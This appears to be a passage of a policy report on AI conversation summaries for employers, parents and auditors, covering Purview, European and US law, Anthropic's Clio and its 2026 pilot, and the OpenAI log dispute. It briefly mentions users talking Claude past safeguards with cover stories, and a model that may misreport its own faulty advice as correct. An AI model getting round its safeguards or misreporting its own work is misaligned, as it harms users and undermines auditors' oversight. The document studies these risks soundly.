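Blocking the paste may be better than reporting it. Purview can stop Copilot from processing prompts that contain chosen kinds of sensitive information. For outside AI websites, it can also warn employees and let them override the warning. A blocked client list never enters the conversation, and the security team needs an alert only when someone overrides a warning. But a blunt rule will also stop an account manager who has a good reason to work with the list.

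### Separating purposes, recipients and stages

The better summary depends on separating the purposes of the company's searches, the people who receive the results, and the stages at which those people learn more. Each separation will cause the company to miss some real cases. There is little public evidence on how many, so the drawbacks below are based on reasoning and on one limitation that Microsoft documents.

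#### Purpose

A company separates purposes by writing down what it is looking for and searching only for that. Microsoft supports this with a setting that raises an alert about AI use only when it involves content the company has marked as a priority, such as client records. Anthropic supports it with separate keys and says the one for usage statistics does not open the compliance interface, so someone can study how many employees use Claude without access to their conversations.

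Section's *Anthropic Claude Connector*, a software vendor's setup guide, asks customers to create one key that covers usage summaries, the activity log and message content. A single key is convenient, but it lets whoever holds it read messages as well as count users.

Narrow searches miss dangers that nobody listed. A search for violations of a client data policy won't detect an employee who asks the assistant how to conceal a conflict of interest or intimidate a colleague. The company can add a policy for threats, with its own justification and recipient, but it will always add each new policy after the first incident of that kind.

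#### Recipient

Security staff should learn about the paste, and personnel staff should learn about the leave when the employee applies for it. The line manager should receive neither the alert nor the conversation, although the security team may remind everyone in the department how to handle client data. Purview similarly separates its own operators' roles, so the people who write monitoring policies cannot investigate alerts, and investigators normally can't change the policies.

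The drawback is that nobody sees all the facts together. Suppose a salesperson has resigned to join a competitor and pastes the client list into the assistant a week before leaving. The security team sees a routine paste, and the personnel department sees a routine resignation. The company can catch most such cases if personnel gives security the departure dates without the reasons. It would still miss someone who has not yet resigned.

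In a small company, one person may run security, handle personnel matters and manage the employee. Separating recipients then achieves nothing, and blocking the paste is the better protection.

#### Stage

Analysts can see a pseudonym at first and learn the person's name only after they confirm a breach. Purview replaces names with labels such as ANON2340 by default. Microsoft's *Manage username privacy in insider risk management* argues that hiding names also makes investigators more objective. This is plausible, since an analyst may judge a friend and a known troublemaker differently. If the label stays the same across alerts, analysts can still notice that one person has pasted three lists in a week.

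This separation makes investigation harder. According to Microsoft, analysts cannot use Purview's data risk graph, a tool for tracing a user's activity, when names are hidden. They also can't tell whether user 2340 is the account manager for those clients, so they may dismiss a real breach or investigate a harmless paste.

Suppose a company receives 100 alerts, of which 20 are real breaches. Analysts review them without seeing names, confirming 18 of the real breaches and wrongly confirming 4 of the other 80 alerts. The company learns 22 names, misses two breaches, and leaves 76 innocent employees anonymous. This is a good trade-off for breaches involving client lists, because the company can often delete those from its own assistant. It would be a bad trade-off for threats of violence, so analysts should be able to restore the name at once in those cases and record why.

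### European human rights law

The main European case, *Bărbulescu v. Romania* at the European Court of Human Rights, concerned Yahoo Messenger chats. A sales engineer in Bucharest had opened an account at his employer's request to answer customers' questions. The company banned private use of its equipment. It monitored the account, found personal conversations with his brother and fiancée, and fired him in 2007, according to the American Society of International Law.

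The Court ruled for the engineer by eleven votes to six, according to its press release, *Monitoring of an employee's electronic communications amounted to a breach* (2017). The violation was Romania's because the European Convention on Human Rights binds states. The Council of Europe explains that the Romanian courts had not established whether the engineer knew in advance that monitoring was possible, why the company had introduced it, or whether a less intrusive method would have worked.

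National courts must now consider six factors, which the legal research service Lexploria lists in its summary of the judgment. These factors favor the narrow alert over a narrative summary of the whole conversation.

| Factor | Alert about the client list | Narrative summary of the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Easy to describe precisely in advance | "We may monitor your use" is too vague |
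| Extent and intrusion | One event | Health, a dispute and work together |
| Employer's reasons | Duty to protect clients | Hard to state for the leave and the grievance |
| Less intrusive methods | Blocking the paste might be enough | The alert would be enough |
| Consequences for the employee | Usually a reminder | Possible harm to the grievance or the job |
| Safeguards | No name until analysts confirm a breach | Few, if a manager reads it |

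The European Court of Human Rights (2020) states in a document for the press that notice must be early and clear about the nature of the monitoring. The judgment also distinguishes monitoring the flow of messages from monitoring their content, which requires a stronger justification. Usage counts describe the flow, while topic lists and narrative summaries describe the content, so an employer can't justify a topic list just by saying it contains no quotations.

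No single factor decides a case. Mirosławski and Barański argue in *The Principle of Proportionality in the Jurisprudence* that the Court increasingly treats proportionality as a way of reasoning through the facts instead of simply weighing one interest against the other. In *López Ribalda and Others v. Spain* (2019), for example, it accepted hidden cameras in a supermarket because the employer had strong grounds to suspect serious theft. An employer with similar evidence of data theft might justify reading conversations without a specific warning, but a general wish to know what staff are doing would not be enough.

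Courts still apply the test to newer devices. In *Guyvan v. Ukraine* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation because Ukrainian judges had not fully assessed these criteria in a case about an employer processing data from a work phone. ICTRecht's *Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) describes a Dutch ruling that an employer goes too far by reading private messages without valid justification, even if they are on business equipment. Both cases undermine the argument that an employer may access private data simply because it owns the system.

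### The GDPR and the ban on inferring emotions

The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, applies directly to private employers. *Workplace Monitoring in Europe* (Mirosławski, 2025) examines how the GDPR and human rights treaties shape national rules on workplace surveillance, with an emphasis on proportionality and transparency. An employer usually has to rely on its "legitimate interests", because employees can rarely consent freely. It must then show that it has a genuine purpose, that it needs the data for that purpose, and that the employee's interests do not outweigh its own.

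Necessity is the hardest of these for a broad summary to meet. The security team needs to know about the client list to protect clients, but it doesn't need to know about the grievance. Including the leave question is also harder to justify because the GDPR generally prohibits using health data unless a specific exception applies. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that this protection extends to data that reveal a sensitive fact only indirectly. The entry "asked about medical leave" may well be covered, even though it doesn't mention an illness.

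The EU's AI Act adds a ban on using AI to infer emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. In guidelines published in February 2025, the European Commission concluded that the ban does not cover emotions inferred from the content of written text. On that reading, it would not prohibit a summary that calls an employee resentful based on what they wrote. The ban itself doesn't specify a kind of data, but the Commission read it together with the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system, which is limited to systems that work from biometric data, such as a face or voice. The ban does cover emotions inferred from the way a person types, because typing rhythm is biometric.

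The guidelines do not bind the courts, but on this reading the summary of J. Novak's typed conversation falls outside the ban. If Novak had spoken to the assistant and the software had detected anger in the voice, the ban would apply. The result is odd for the employee, since the label does the same damage either way. The GDPR's necessity test still gives some protection, because the security team does not need to know anyone's mood to remove a client list.

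### United States law

American law gives private employers much more freedom. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 restricts intercepting messages and breaking into stored ones, but it has exceptions for consent and for access that the service provider authorizes. Courts have applied the second exception to employers that searched their own email systems. Workplace assistants fit both exceptions fairly easily, since the provider gives the employer access by contract and most employers have staff accept a monitoring policy. New York, Connecticut and Delaware require employers to give notice of electronic monitoring, but they don't require the monitoring to be proportionate.

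The draft grievance may have stronger protection than the rest of the conversation. The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees, with or without a union, when they act together over pay or working conditions. Employers may not spy on this activity or punish people for it. The Act usually does not cover a complaint about one person's own treatment, but it can cover a complaint made on behalf of colleagues or meant to rally them. Software cannot reliably classify the draft, because the employee may not have decided yet which kind of complaint to make.

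The Act's limits on routine monitoring are unsettled. In a 2022 memo, the general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, urged the Board to presume that monitoring is unlawful if it would tend to discourage a reasonable employee from protected activity. The acting general counsel withdrew the memo in February 2025, but the older rules against spying and retaliation remain.

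Those rules give American employers a self-interested reason to prefer the narrow summary. An employee who alleges punishment for organizing colleagues normally has to show that the employer knew about the organizing. Suppose a manager reads that Novak is drafting a grievance on behalf of colleagues and later dismisses Novak over the client list. The manager's knowledge would help Novak argue that the grievance was part of the motive, though it would not prove retaliation. If Novak showed that the grievance was part of the motive, the company would have to prove that it would have dismissed Novak anyway. Both the manager and the company are in a much easier position if the manager never received that information.

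## What to show an auditor

An auditor checks the AI system or its maker, whereas an employer usually wants to know what one employee did. An auditor looking at the bankruptcy conversation would ask whether the chatbot explained the law correctly, whether it suggested seeing a debt adviser, and how often it fails people in that position.

A summary for a parent or employer mainly exposes the monitored user, while an aggregate summary for an auditor can embarrass the company being audited. Because that company also writes the summary, the auditor needs some way to check whether it is true.

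### How Anthropic's tool works

Suppose the adult considering bankruptcy is a caterer in Leeds who owes £40,000 and hasn't told the family. The caterer asks Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, whether bankruptcy would mean losing the house, and the conversation then goes through Clio, which Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights.

The tool starts with a random sample, and Tamkin and colleagues describe two ways to draw it. One picks conversations at random, so a short exchange is as likely to be chosen as a long one. The other picks Claude's replies at random and keeps the conversations they came from, which favors long conversations. If people in serious debt tend to have long conversations, the second method will make debt look more common than the first would.

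**Answering questions.** A model answers the same set of questions about each conversation and leaves out private details. Some questions have fixed answers, such as whether Claude suggested professional help, and the tool counts these. Others are open-ended, such as what the user wanted. For the caterer, the model might write, "The user wants to know how personal bankruptcy affects home ownership." This answer already omits the city, the job, the family and the amount.

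To group the open-ended answers, software first converts each one into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. Answers with similar meanings get similar lists. A standard method called *k*-means then sorts the answers into *k* groups. It starts with *k* centers, assigns each answer to the nearest one, moves each center to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The analyst chooses *k*, which can be in the thousands. A small *k* might put the caterer's question in a group about personal finance, while a large *k* might put it in a narrower group about bankruptcy and housing.

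The tool discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts. The account minimum matters because one person could start 60 conversations about the same debt. If hardly anyone else in the sample asked about bankruptcy and housing, the caterer's group would be dropped or merged into a broader one.

**Describing the groups.** A model reads a sample of the one-sentence answers in each remaining group and writes a title and a short description. The caterer's group might become "Explain how personal bankruptcy affects homes and other property". The model also arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so this one might come under debt advice, and debt advice under legal and financial guidance.

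Finally, a model reads every description and removes any group whose description contains private information. For example, if a description mentioned caterers in Leeds, the model should remove that group.

The analyst sees the group's title, description and size. The caterer has added one to that size. In 2024, Tamkin and colleagues estimated the cost at $48.81 per 100,000 conversations, or about a twentieth of a cent each. An auditor could therefore afford a large sample.

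The minimum group size protects the caterer, but it also hides rare failures. If Claude advised three people in the sample to hide property from a bankruptcy court, the auditor would probably never see a group about it. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that the tool isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and can't prove that a behavior never occurs.

### The 2026 pilot

In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside research groups design their own studies of Claude conversations. Anthropic believes these were the first public, independent studies of an AI company's own usage data. The groups were a Stanford lab that studies language technology, an Oxford lab that studies how people process information, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic already had relationships with all three.

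Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes the procedure. Each research team wrote its questions, and Anthropic's staff helped put them in a form the tool could use. The researchers then tried the questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, where they could compare the tool's answers with the text. They revised their questions, Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed them, and Anthropic then ran the tool on conversations from April and May 2026. The researchers never saw transcripts of these conversations. Anthropic's staff read the title and description of every group of conversations before passing them on.

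| | Stanford | Oxford | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | How people divide work with Claude | How people feel while using Claude | How much time Claude saves programmers |
| Sample | About 250,000 Claude.ai conversations | About 250,000 Claude.ai conversations | About 250,000 conversations in Claude Code, a programming tool |
| Groups Anthropic altered or removed | 1.9% | 3.33% | 1.8% |
| Share of conversations in those groups | 4.28% | 3.85% | 2.96% |

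The contracts allowed Anthropic to review the work for only four things: user privacy, information that could help people break its usage rules, its own confidential information, and the accuracy of the research. The researchers could publish findings that were inconvenient for Anthropic. When they sent in their drafts, Anthropic asked them to correct some of their descriptions of the tool.

The first results show that an aggregate summary can be useful without exposing anyone. The Stanford lab found that in more than half of the conversations, people gave Claude consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. This was most common when they wanted professional guidance, particularly on legal or financial questions. Without reading about the caterer's debts, a regulator could use that finding to decide whether chatbots need rules on debt advice.

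#### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic shared most of the groups that described misuse but held back those that described how people got around Claude's safeguards. To give an invented example, it would share a group about forging bank statements but not one explaining which cover story persuaded Claude to help. It told the researchers which groups it had changed and gave a brief reason for each.

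The numbers fit that explanation better than they fit a privacy problem. In the Stanford study, the altered groups made up 1.9% of all groups but held 4.28% of the conversations, so they were on average more than twice the usual size. Groups that risk identifying someone are more likely to be small.

Anthropic withheld more from Oxford than the table shows. It withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had produced misleading descriptions, and it left that question out of the 3.33%.

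Anthropic published the same data it gave the researchers, so it makes sense that it held back methods for defeating safeguards. But an auditor checking whether the safeguards work would need to see the groups it withheld. Anthropic could show those to the auditor in confidence and publish the rest.

#### Whose conversations were missing

The samples contained no conversations from business accounts or from products that other companies build on Claude. They would therefore have left out the employee's grievance, as well as the caterer's questions if those had been asked through a debt charity's chatbot. METR's sample was narrower, since it came only from consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. The results describe individual consumers, so an auditor could not use them to judge how Claude performs in a bank or a hospital.

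### When results lead back to an account

Anthropic's own safety staff are auditors too, and they use a different version of Clio. This version has no minimum group size and skips the final privacy check, and staff can link its results to individual accounts. According to Anthropic's help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, only a small number of authorized staff may see those results.

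The staff need this version because they can't tell from statistics alone which accounts to ban. Besides the spam network, they used it to find accounts that were reselling access to Claude and a set of accounts that used an identical complex prompt for sexual role-play. When a group looks suspicious, designated staff read the conversations and investigate the accounts. Anthropic does not automatically ban people whose conversations land in a particular group.

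The searches can also cover people who have done nothing wrong. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic had Claude pick out conversations about American politics and voting, then ran the tool on them. Some groups of conversations were harmless, such as one about explaining the political system. Others led to closer review. Most of the election-related activity Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning that its rules prohibit, such as writing campaign material.

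Both versions summarize conversations in the same way, but they create different information flows.

| | Research version | Safety version |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Researchers and sometimes the public | A few authorized safety staff |
| Subject | A population of users | Possibly one account holder |
| Kind of information | Common topics and behavior | A possible breach of the rules |
| Transmission principle | Only in groups above a minimum size | Only to investigate misuse |

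In the research version, the caterer is one of many people asking about bankruptcy. In the safety version, the same question could end up in a group about hiding property from creditors, and a staff member could then open the caterer's conversation. A one-sentence summary may not show whether the caterer asked a legitimate question about which possessions the law protects or asked how to conceal a house.

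The research version's privacy protections therefore can't justify the safety version. A better justification is that any large service has to investigate fraud and abuse, as banks do when they look for suspicious payments, and that users can expect this if the company tells them. This justifies letting a few people look for specific breaches, but not giving the results to the marketing department or a user's employer.

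The two versions are also connected, because when research turns up signs of misuse, Anthropic gives the aggregate results to its safety team, which could then run an account-linked search on the same subject. That is a reasonable way to find abuse, but a company that tells users it studies only broad patterns should also tell them, in the same place, that those patterns can lead to an investigation.

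### The pilot judged as an audit

Anthropic presented the pilot as research, not as an audit of its products, but an audit based on summaries could work in much the same way. The pilot shows where such an audit would be weak.

The researchers were free to choose their questions and draw their own conclusions, but they depended on Anthropic for all their evidence. Anthropic drew the sample, ran its own model on transcripts that outsiders could not open, reviewed the results, and had the final say on what to release. A financial auditor would be in a similar position if a company handed over its accounts but withheld the invoices.

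A summary written by the same model that gave the advice could mislead an auditor even if everyone is honest. Suppose Claude misunderstands a rule about jointly owned homes and gives the caterer the wrong advice. If Claude also writes the summary, it may misunderstand the rule again and record the advice as correct. The auditor would then receive a favorable report based on the error the audit was meant to find.

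In the pilot, some questions worked well on WildChat but gave misleading categories on real Claude conversations, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use. Anthropic writes that badly worded questions can put conversations in the wrong categories, and that these mistakes are "hard to catch" because nobody can read the conversations. To reduce such errors, Anthropic's own researchers reword a question many times over several weeks. The outside researchers couldn't do this because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review.

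Anthropic warns that the tool's descriptions tend to make problems sound worse than they are, and there is no sign that they are biased in Anthropic's favor. But an auditor also needs to know how large the errors are, and can't measure them without reading some of the conversations.

The withheld Oxford question shows the same difficulty. Anthropic was probably right that the wording caused the problem, and withholding misleading results protected the study. But a less honest company could withhold a damaging result in the same way and blame the wording, and the researchers would have no transcripts to challenge it with.

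How much this matters depends on what the auditor will do with the results. Summaries are good enough to estimate roughly how many people ask a chatbot about debt, because a company has little reason to distort that figure. They are weak evidence of whether a company has broken the law, since it may have a lot to lose from an accurate answer.

### What a court ordered

The New York Times and other publishers, which are suing OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement, wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduces their articles and refused to rely on OpenAI's account of its own records. OpenAI offered to search its logs and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected that plan and in November 2025 ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million de-identified conversations. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on January 5, 2026,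 according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) confirms the date and the number of logs.

OpenAI (2025) had objected that more than 99.99% of the 20 million conversations had nothing to do with the publishers' claims. If so, fewer than 2,000 were relevant, and the rest could include conversations as personal as the caterer's. The objection has merit, because the publishers needed only the number of unrelated conversations, not their contents, to calculate how often ChatGPT copied their work. But someone other than OpenAI had to be able to examine those conversations to confirm that they were unrelated.

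#### How the order worked in practice

In a court filing, the publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026) describe a long struggle over the logs. OpenAI delivered them in December 2025 after an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions, or about 950 per conversation. At a hearing in January, Judge Wang called the data "unusable", and a week later OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions.

The filing alleges that OpenAI replaced more than a million conversations in the sample because it had let the originals be deleted, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. It also alleges that OpenAI failed to disclose that it already had 78 million de-identified conversations. In July 2026, the publishers asked the court to penalize the company. O'Brien and Noveck (2026), in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, quote one of the publishers' lawyers accusing OpenAI of "hiding and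 destroying evidence".

These are one side's claims. OpenAI maintains in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that it obeyed the order, and describes access controls meant to stop the Times from copying or printing irrelevant material. It also reports that the court dismissed some of the publishers' claims in August 2026. The main dispute was still open in early November, when Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the publishers were awaiting a ruling on summary judgment, which can decide claims without a trial.

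The publishers were able to expose the excessive redactions because they had the documents and could complain to a judge. If a summarizing tool's privacy filter removed too much, an outside auditor would see only a vaguer description and might not realize that anything was missing.

This openness reduced users' privacy. De-identification can remove the caterer's name and still leave the story of the lost house and the uninformed family. The users had no part in the lawsuit, and the recipients were businesses they had never dealt with. Courts can compel disclosure because justice sometimes requires evidence that people would prefer to keep private, but a routine audit is not important enough to justify a transfer on that scale.

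A company also cannot promise that outsiders will only see summaries. OpenAI reports that Anthropic was willing to hand over five million of its users' conversations in a separate lawsuit.

### Between summaries and full logs

An auditor can check a summary without obtaining millions of conversations.

| Method | What an outsider can check | Real conversations an outsider can read |
|---|---|---|
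| Summaries alone | Whether the conclusions follow from the summaries | None |
| Test conversations | Whether the tool correctly counts cases the auditor invented | None |
| Sworn reviewer | Whether summaries match real conversations | A few hundred |
| Full logs | Almost anything in the sample | Millions, though software does most of the searching |

#### A sworn reviewer

A sworn reviewer would read a small random sample of conversations in a secure room, compare them with the tool's answers and descriptions, and report only how many of those answers and descriptions were wrong. The auditor or a regulator should choose the reviewer, who would face legal penalties for revealing anything else. Before the review, software should mask names and contact details but leave enough text for the reviewer to make the comparison.

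Anthropic's staff already did a check of this kind for the 2024 paper, comparing 200 conversations with their summaries. Authorized staff can also open examples from a group. The main change would be to let someone independent read the conversations.

Reading a few hundred conversations is enough to catch common errors. If the reviewer reads 300 at random and finds no mistakes, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 1%. But if those 300 are drawn from a sample of 250,000, the caterer's conversation has only about a 1-in-830 chance of being read.

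A random sample is likely to miss rare failures. If 1 conversation in 10,000 contains dangerous advice, there is a 97% chance that a random sample of 300 contains none. The reviewer should also read extra conversations from the groups that matter most to the audit, such as those about debt, and from groups that the tool dropped for being too small, where a rare failure is most likely to be.

Under contextual integrity, showing a private conversation to an auditor is a new flow of information that needs its own justification. An auditor who only wants to count bankruptcy conversations doesn't need to read the caterer's. Checking that the count is right requires reading some conversations, but not knowing who wrote them. Similarly, hospital inspectors read patients' records to check the hospital, and the records stay confidential because the inspectors may not repeat what they read.

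The company should tell users about the reviewer in advance. It could also let them opt out, but if people with embarrassing debts opted out more often than others, the reviewer would see too few of the conversations where bad advice does the most harm.

#### Who controls the room

The Times case also shows how a secure room can go wrong. In 2024, the court arranged for the publishers to inspect OpenAI's training data, not its chat logs, on laptops in a room in San Francisco. The publishers complained of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week, and later said that OpenAI's engineers had erased their programs and search results from one machine. OpenAI replies that the publishers had asked for the change that caused the problem, and that they lost no actual data and only had to rerun their searches.

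Whichever account is right, the company being audited shouldn't have sole control of the room. An independent host could run the computers and record every change, so the two sides wouldn't have to argue about what happened.

The auditor also needs to know that nobody has swapped the conversations. When the company draws the sample, it could give the auditor a digital fingerprint of each conversation, a short code that changes if even one character of the text changes. The reviewer could then confirm that the conversations in the room are the originals. If a user had since deleted a conversation, its fingerprint would remain, so the auditor would know how many were missing without learning what they contained. A fingerprint can't show that the company chose the sample fairly, so the auditor should also supply the random numbers used to pick it.

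#### Test conversations

An auditor can test the tool with invented conversations, without access to real ones. Suppose the auditor writes 1,000, 200 of them with wrong advice about bankruptcy. The host of the secure room mixes all 1,000 into the real sample. The company runs the tool with and without them, using a fixed question about whether the advice was wrong. If the tool counts 150 more conversations with wrong advice when the invented ones are included, and none of the 150 are among the 800 sound ones, it has caught 75% of the invented conversations with bad advice.

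The host has to add the test conversations after the company has drawn the sample. If the auditor typed them into ordinary accounts during a period with 100 million conversations, and the tool sampled 250,000, each would have a 1-in-400 chance of selection, and probably none of the 200 bad ones would be sampled. Anthropic relies partly on the same odds when it argues that an attacker could not easily plant conversations to expose a user.

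Invented conversations are usually tidier than real ones, so the tool may do better on them than on a rambling account of someone's debts. They also can't be used to measure how often Claude gives bad advice in practice. An auditor could use them to test the tool every time the company changes it, and save the sworn reviewer for decisions with serious consequences, such as whether to fine the company. Anthropic found that even the pilot was slow and took a lot of staff time, and a reviewer would add to the delay and the workload.

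## Keeping the summary true to the conversation

An auditor with a secure room and a sworn reviewer can compare summaries with the conversations they describe, but a parent or a security analyst usually has only a few sentences of summary and can't tell a false one from a true one. The company that writes the summaries therefore needs to learn how they go wrong, and how often, before it sends any.

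### Six kinds of distortion

The table gives an invented example of each kind, all based on a teenager's conversations.

| Distortion | In the conversation | In the summary | Usual effect on the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Questions for an essay, and a remark about skipping meals | "Asked for help with an essay" | False comfort |
| Invention | "This essay is killing me" | "Expressed suicidal thoughts" | Overreaction |
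| Change of severity | Skipped lunch twice | "Is refusing food" | Overreaction here; false comfort if the summary plays a danger down |
| Loss of who said what | The chatbot named fainting as a warning sign | "Reported fainting" | Usually overreaction |
| Fiction or quotation reported as fact | A short story whose narrator cuts herself | "Described cutting herself" | Overreaction |
| Loss of order | Skipped meals in March, ate normally by May | "Eats normally at times but skips meals" | Overreaction here; false comfort if the trouble came last |

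AI tools can make serious errors by recording things nobody said. Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* describes a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British think tank, of 39 social workers who had used AI transcription tools. One found that a tool had recorded suicidal thoughts although the client had never mentioned any. The social worker caught the mistake before it reached the case notes.

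A model can also invent a reason for something that did happen. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, an AI summary of a simulated medical record attributed a higher dose of a diabetes drug to the patient's worsening condition. According to the record, the dose went up because the patient had tolerated the lower one. The summary that attributed J. Novak's pasting of the client list to resentment contained the same kind of error.

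Attribution is a particular problem with chatbots because the chatbot often writes most of the words. Doctors see similar mistakes in notes that AI tools draft from consultations. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports a note that listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's own. Another note got the order of events wrong, confusing a drug the patient had stopped years ago with one stopped the day before.

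Software can also misclassify games and stories. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's safety classifiers often flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters as harmful. If an employee pastes in a customer's threatening email and asks how to answer it, a summary could attribute the threat to the employee. Conversely, a teenager may present a real problem as a story or as a friend's, and a summary that accepts this at face value gives false comfort.

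Exaggerations in a summary are easier to discover than omissions. A parent who reads that a child is cutting herself will ask about it, and may soon learn that the words came from a short story. If the summary says only "asked for help with an essay", the parent has no reason to ask and may never learn what was left out. An employee is less protected against exaggeration than a child with a calm parent, because a company may open an investigation before asking for an explanation.

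### Anthropic's advice on reading its summaries

In August 2026, Anthropic published the guidance it had written for its outside researchers on interpreting Clio's results. It advised them to treat the descriptions as Claude's interpretations, not objective measurements.

Some errors come from the question. If a question requires a judgment about every conversation, Claude will make one even when the conversation contains no evidence for it. Anthropic's hypothetical example is a question about each user's attitude to running. Claude might decide that someone who asked for book recommendations dislikes running, because reading suggests a preference for sitting still. Similarly, if a researcher asks for a criticism of each conversation, Claude will find one even where it behaved well.

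A company could easily build this mistake into a product for parents. If the weekly report has a line for the "main concern" in each conversation, the parent of a teenager who has 40 conversations will receive 40 concerns. Algebra homework might appear as "possible overreliance on AI", and a question about a headache as "unexplained physical symptoms".

The instructions for describing groups of conversations have a similar effect, because they direct Claude to slightly prefer descriptions that state harmful behavior clearly and not to hesitate over sensitive topics. Anthropic finds this useful for detecting real harms, but it makes the tool favor catching harms over avoiding false alarms. Claude also tends to name a problem when asked about harm, which adds to the effect. It can describe legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice" and a correct answer without caveats as "overconfidence".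 Even if Claude correctly told the caterer how bankruptcy affects a house, the conversation could end up under a heading that suggests malpractice.

Grouping conversations can exaggerate further, because a group's description tends to emphasize its most worrying conversations. Anthropic therefore recommends using the descriptions to learn what kinds of problems can occur, and strongly advises against using them to estimate how often they occur. The size of a group also depends partly on chance, since two runs on the same data produce different groups. Anthropic recommends using questions with fixed categories for counting.

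The tool also gives each conversation only one description, although about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover several topics. The description of the conversation about the depression essay and the skipped meals could therefore leave out one of those subjects.

Anthropic has an interest in persuading people that reports of Claude's faults are exaggerated, and the guidance doesn't measure the exaggeration. But the company published the instructions in 2024, and the wording supports its explanation. Anthropic also followed its warning when it withheld the answers to Oxford's badly worded question. A weekly report on one teenager is unlikely to get the staff review that caught that problem.

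### What Clio's accuracy test measured

The best-known figure for Clio's accuracy, 94%, is the share of conversations it placed under the right topic in a test where random guessing would achieve 5%. Tamkin and colleagues chose 20 broad topics, such as financial planning and investment, and had Claude write 19,476 conversations about them in 15 languages. Clio summarized the conversations and sorted them into small groups without being given the topics, then assigned each group to one of the 20.

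Clio did less well on a second set of 19,488 conversations about harmful subjects, assigning 84% of them to the correct topic out of 18. Tamkin and colleagues attribute some of the drop to Claude's evasiveness about such subjects, which affected both the invented conversations and the summaries. Some of the topics also overlapped, such as fringe conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health practices.

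The test shows that Clio can recover the broad subjects of a large collection of conversations, but not that its individual summaries are faithful. If a summary turned two missed lunches into an eating disorder, the conversation would probably still be grouped under health and count as correct. Claude may also understand conversations written by another version of Claude more easily than real ones. Anthropic warns that the accuracy figures in the 2024 paper cover only questions about topics, so they aren't evidence that descriptions of users' emotions or Claude's behavior are accurate.

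The paper's hand check of 200 real conversations is more relevant to reports on individuals. In that check, 96% of the summaries were accurate: 98% for the 100 conversations that safety software had flagged and 93% for the 100 chosen at random. With a sample that small, the true rate for ordinary conversations could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 97%.

Most of the failures occurred in long conversations on several subjects, where the summary left out some of the user's requests but usually kept the more harmful ones. A summary of the 15-year-old's conversation might therefore mention the depression and the skipped meals but omit the essay, which is the innocent explanation for half of it.

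#### From populations to one child

Mistakes can cancel out in a count. Suppose that in a large sample, Clio files 60 conversations about debt under law and 60 about law under debt. All 120 are in the wrong place, but both totals are right, so a regulator can still learn how many people ask about debt. Mistakes cancel only if they run in both directions. If Clio consistently exaggerated harm, the totals would be distorted however large the sample was.

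Labeling errors don't cancel out in a report on one child. If the tool labels a question about a novel as self-harm and a remark about self-harm as literature, the total for each topic is still correct, but the parent worries about the wrong conversation.

Small error rates also add up. Suppose a tool has a 94% chance of labeling each of a teenager's 40 weekly conversations correctly, and its errors are independent. The chance that all 40 labels are right is 0.94⁴⁰, or about 8%, so the parent would get a list with no mistakes about one week in 12. The average list would contain 2.4 mistakes. At 93% accuracy, the rate for ordinary conversations in the hand check, the chance that all 40 are right falls to about 5%.

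Most of these mistakes would be trivial, such as a recipe filed under health. They also would not be independent. A teenager who writes plainly about homework might get accurate lists for months, while one who writes fiction, jokes and slang might get several mistakes every week. The average would not show how badly the tool serves the second teenager.

### Error rates in medical and care records

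There are no good published figures for errors in chatbot summaries written for parents or employers. The nearest evidence comes from medicine, where doctors use AI scribes that listen to a consultation and draft the note.

Taylor and colleagues studied 31 physicians who used a scribe at the University of California, Davis, in July and August 2024. The physicians rated 356 draft notes from their own visits, typically within about four hours. They found omissions in 18% of the drafts, invented details in 11.5%, and real remarks that the scribe had wrongly included or attributed to the wrong person in 9.3%. About two-thirds of the drafts had no reported problem. But 5.3% contained an error that could have caused serious harm if nobody had corrected it, such as a false statement that the patient had diabetes.

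The physicians relied partly on memory, so they may have missed some errors. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) had doctors check 450 AI notes against transcripts, sentence by sentence. Two doctors reviewed each note, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. They found that 1.47% of the sentences in the notes were made up, and that the notes left out 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts.

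Those percentages seem low because they are measured per sentence. The 450 notes contained 84 inventions that could have changed a patient's diagnosis or treatment, or about one for every five notes. They also had 286 equally serious omissions, or about two for every three notes. Some of the notes came from experimental instructions that worked badly, so the best version would do better than this average. Most of the researchers work for a company that makes such a tool, which gives them a reason to prefer the smaller-looking figure, though they published both.

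*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a proposed checklist for such studies, cites published rates of invention from 1.47% to 61.6%. Differences in counting probably explain part of this range. A company that advertises "98% accuracy" should specify whether it means 98% of sentences, summaries or people.

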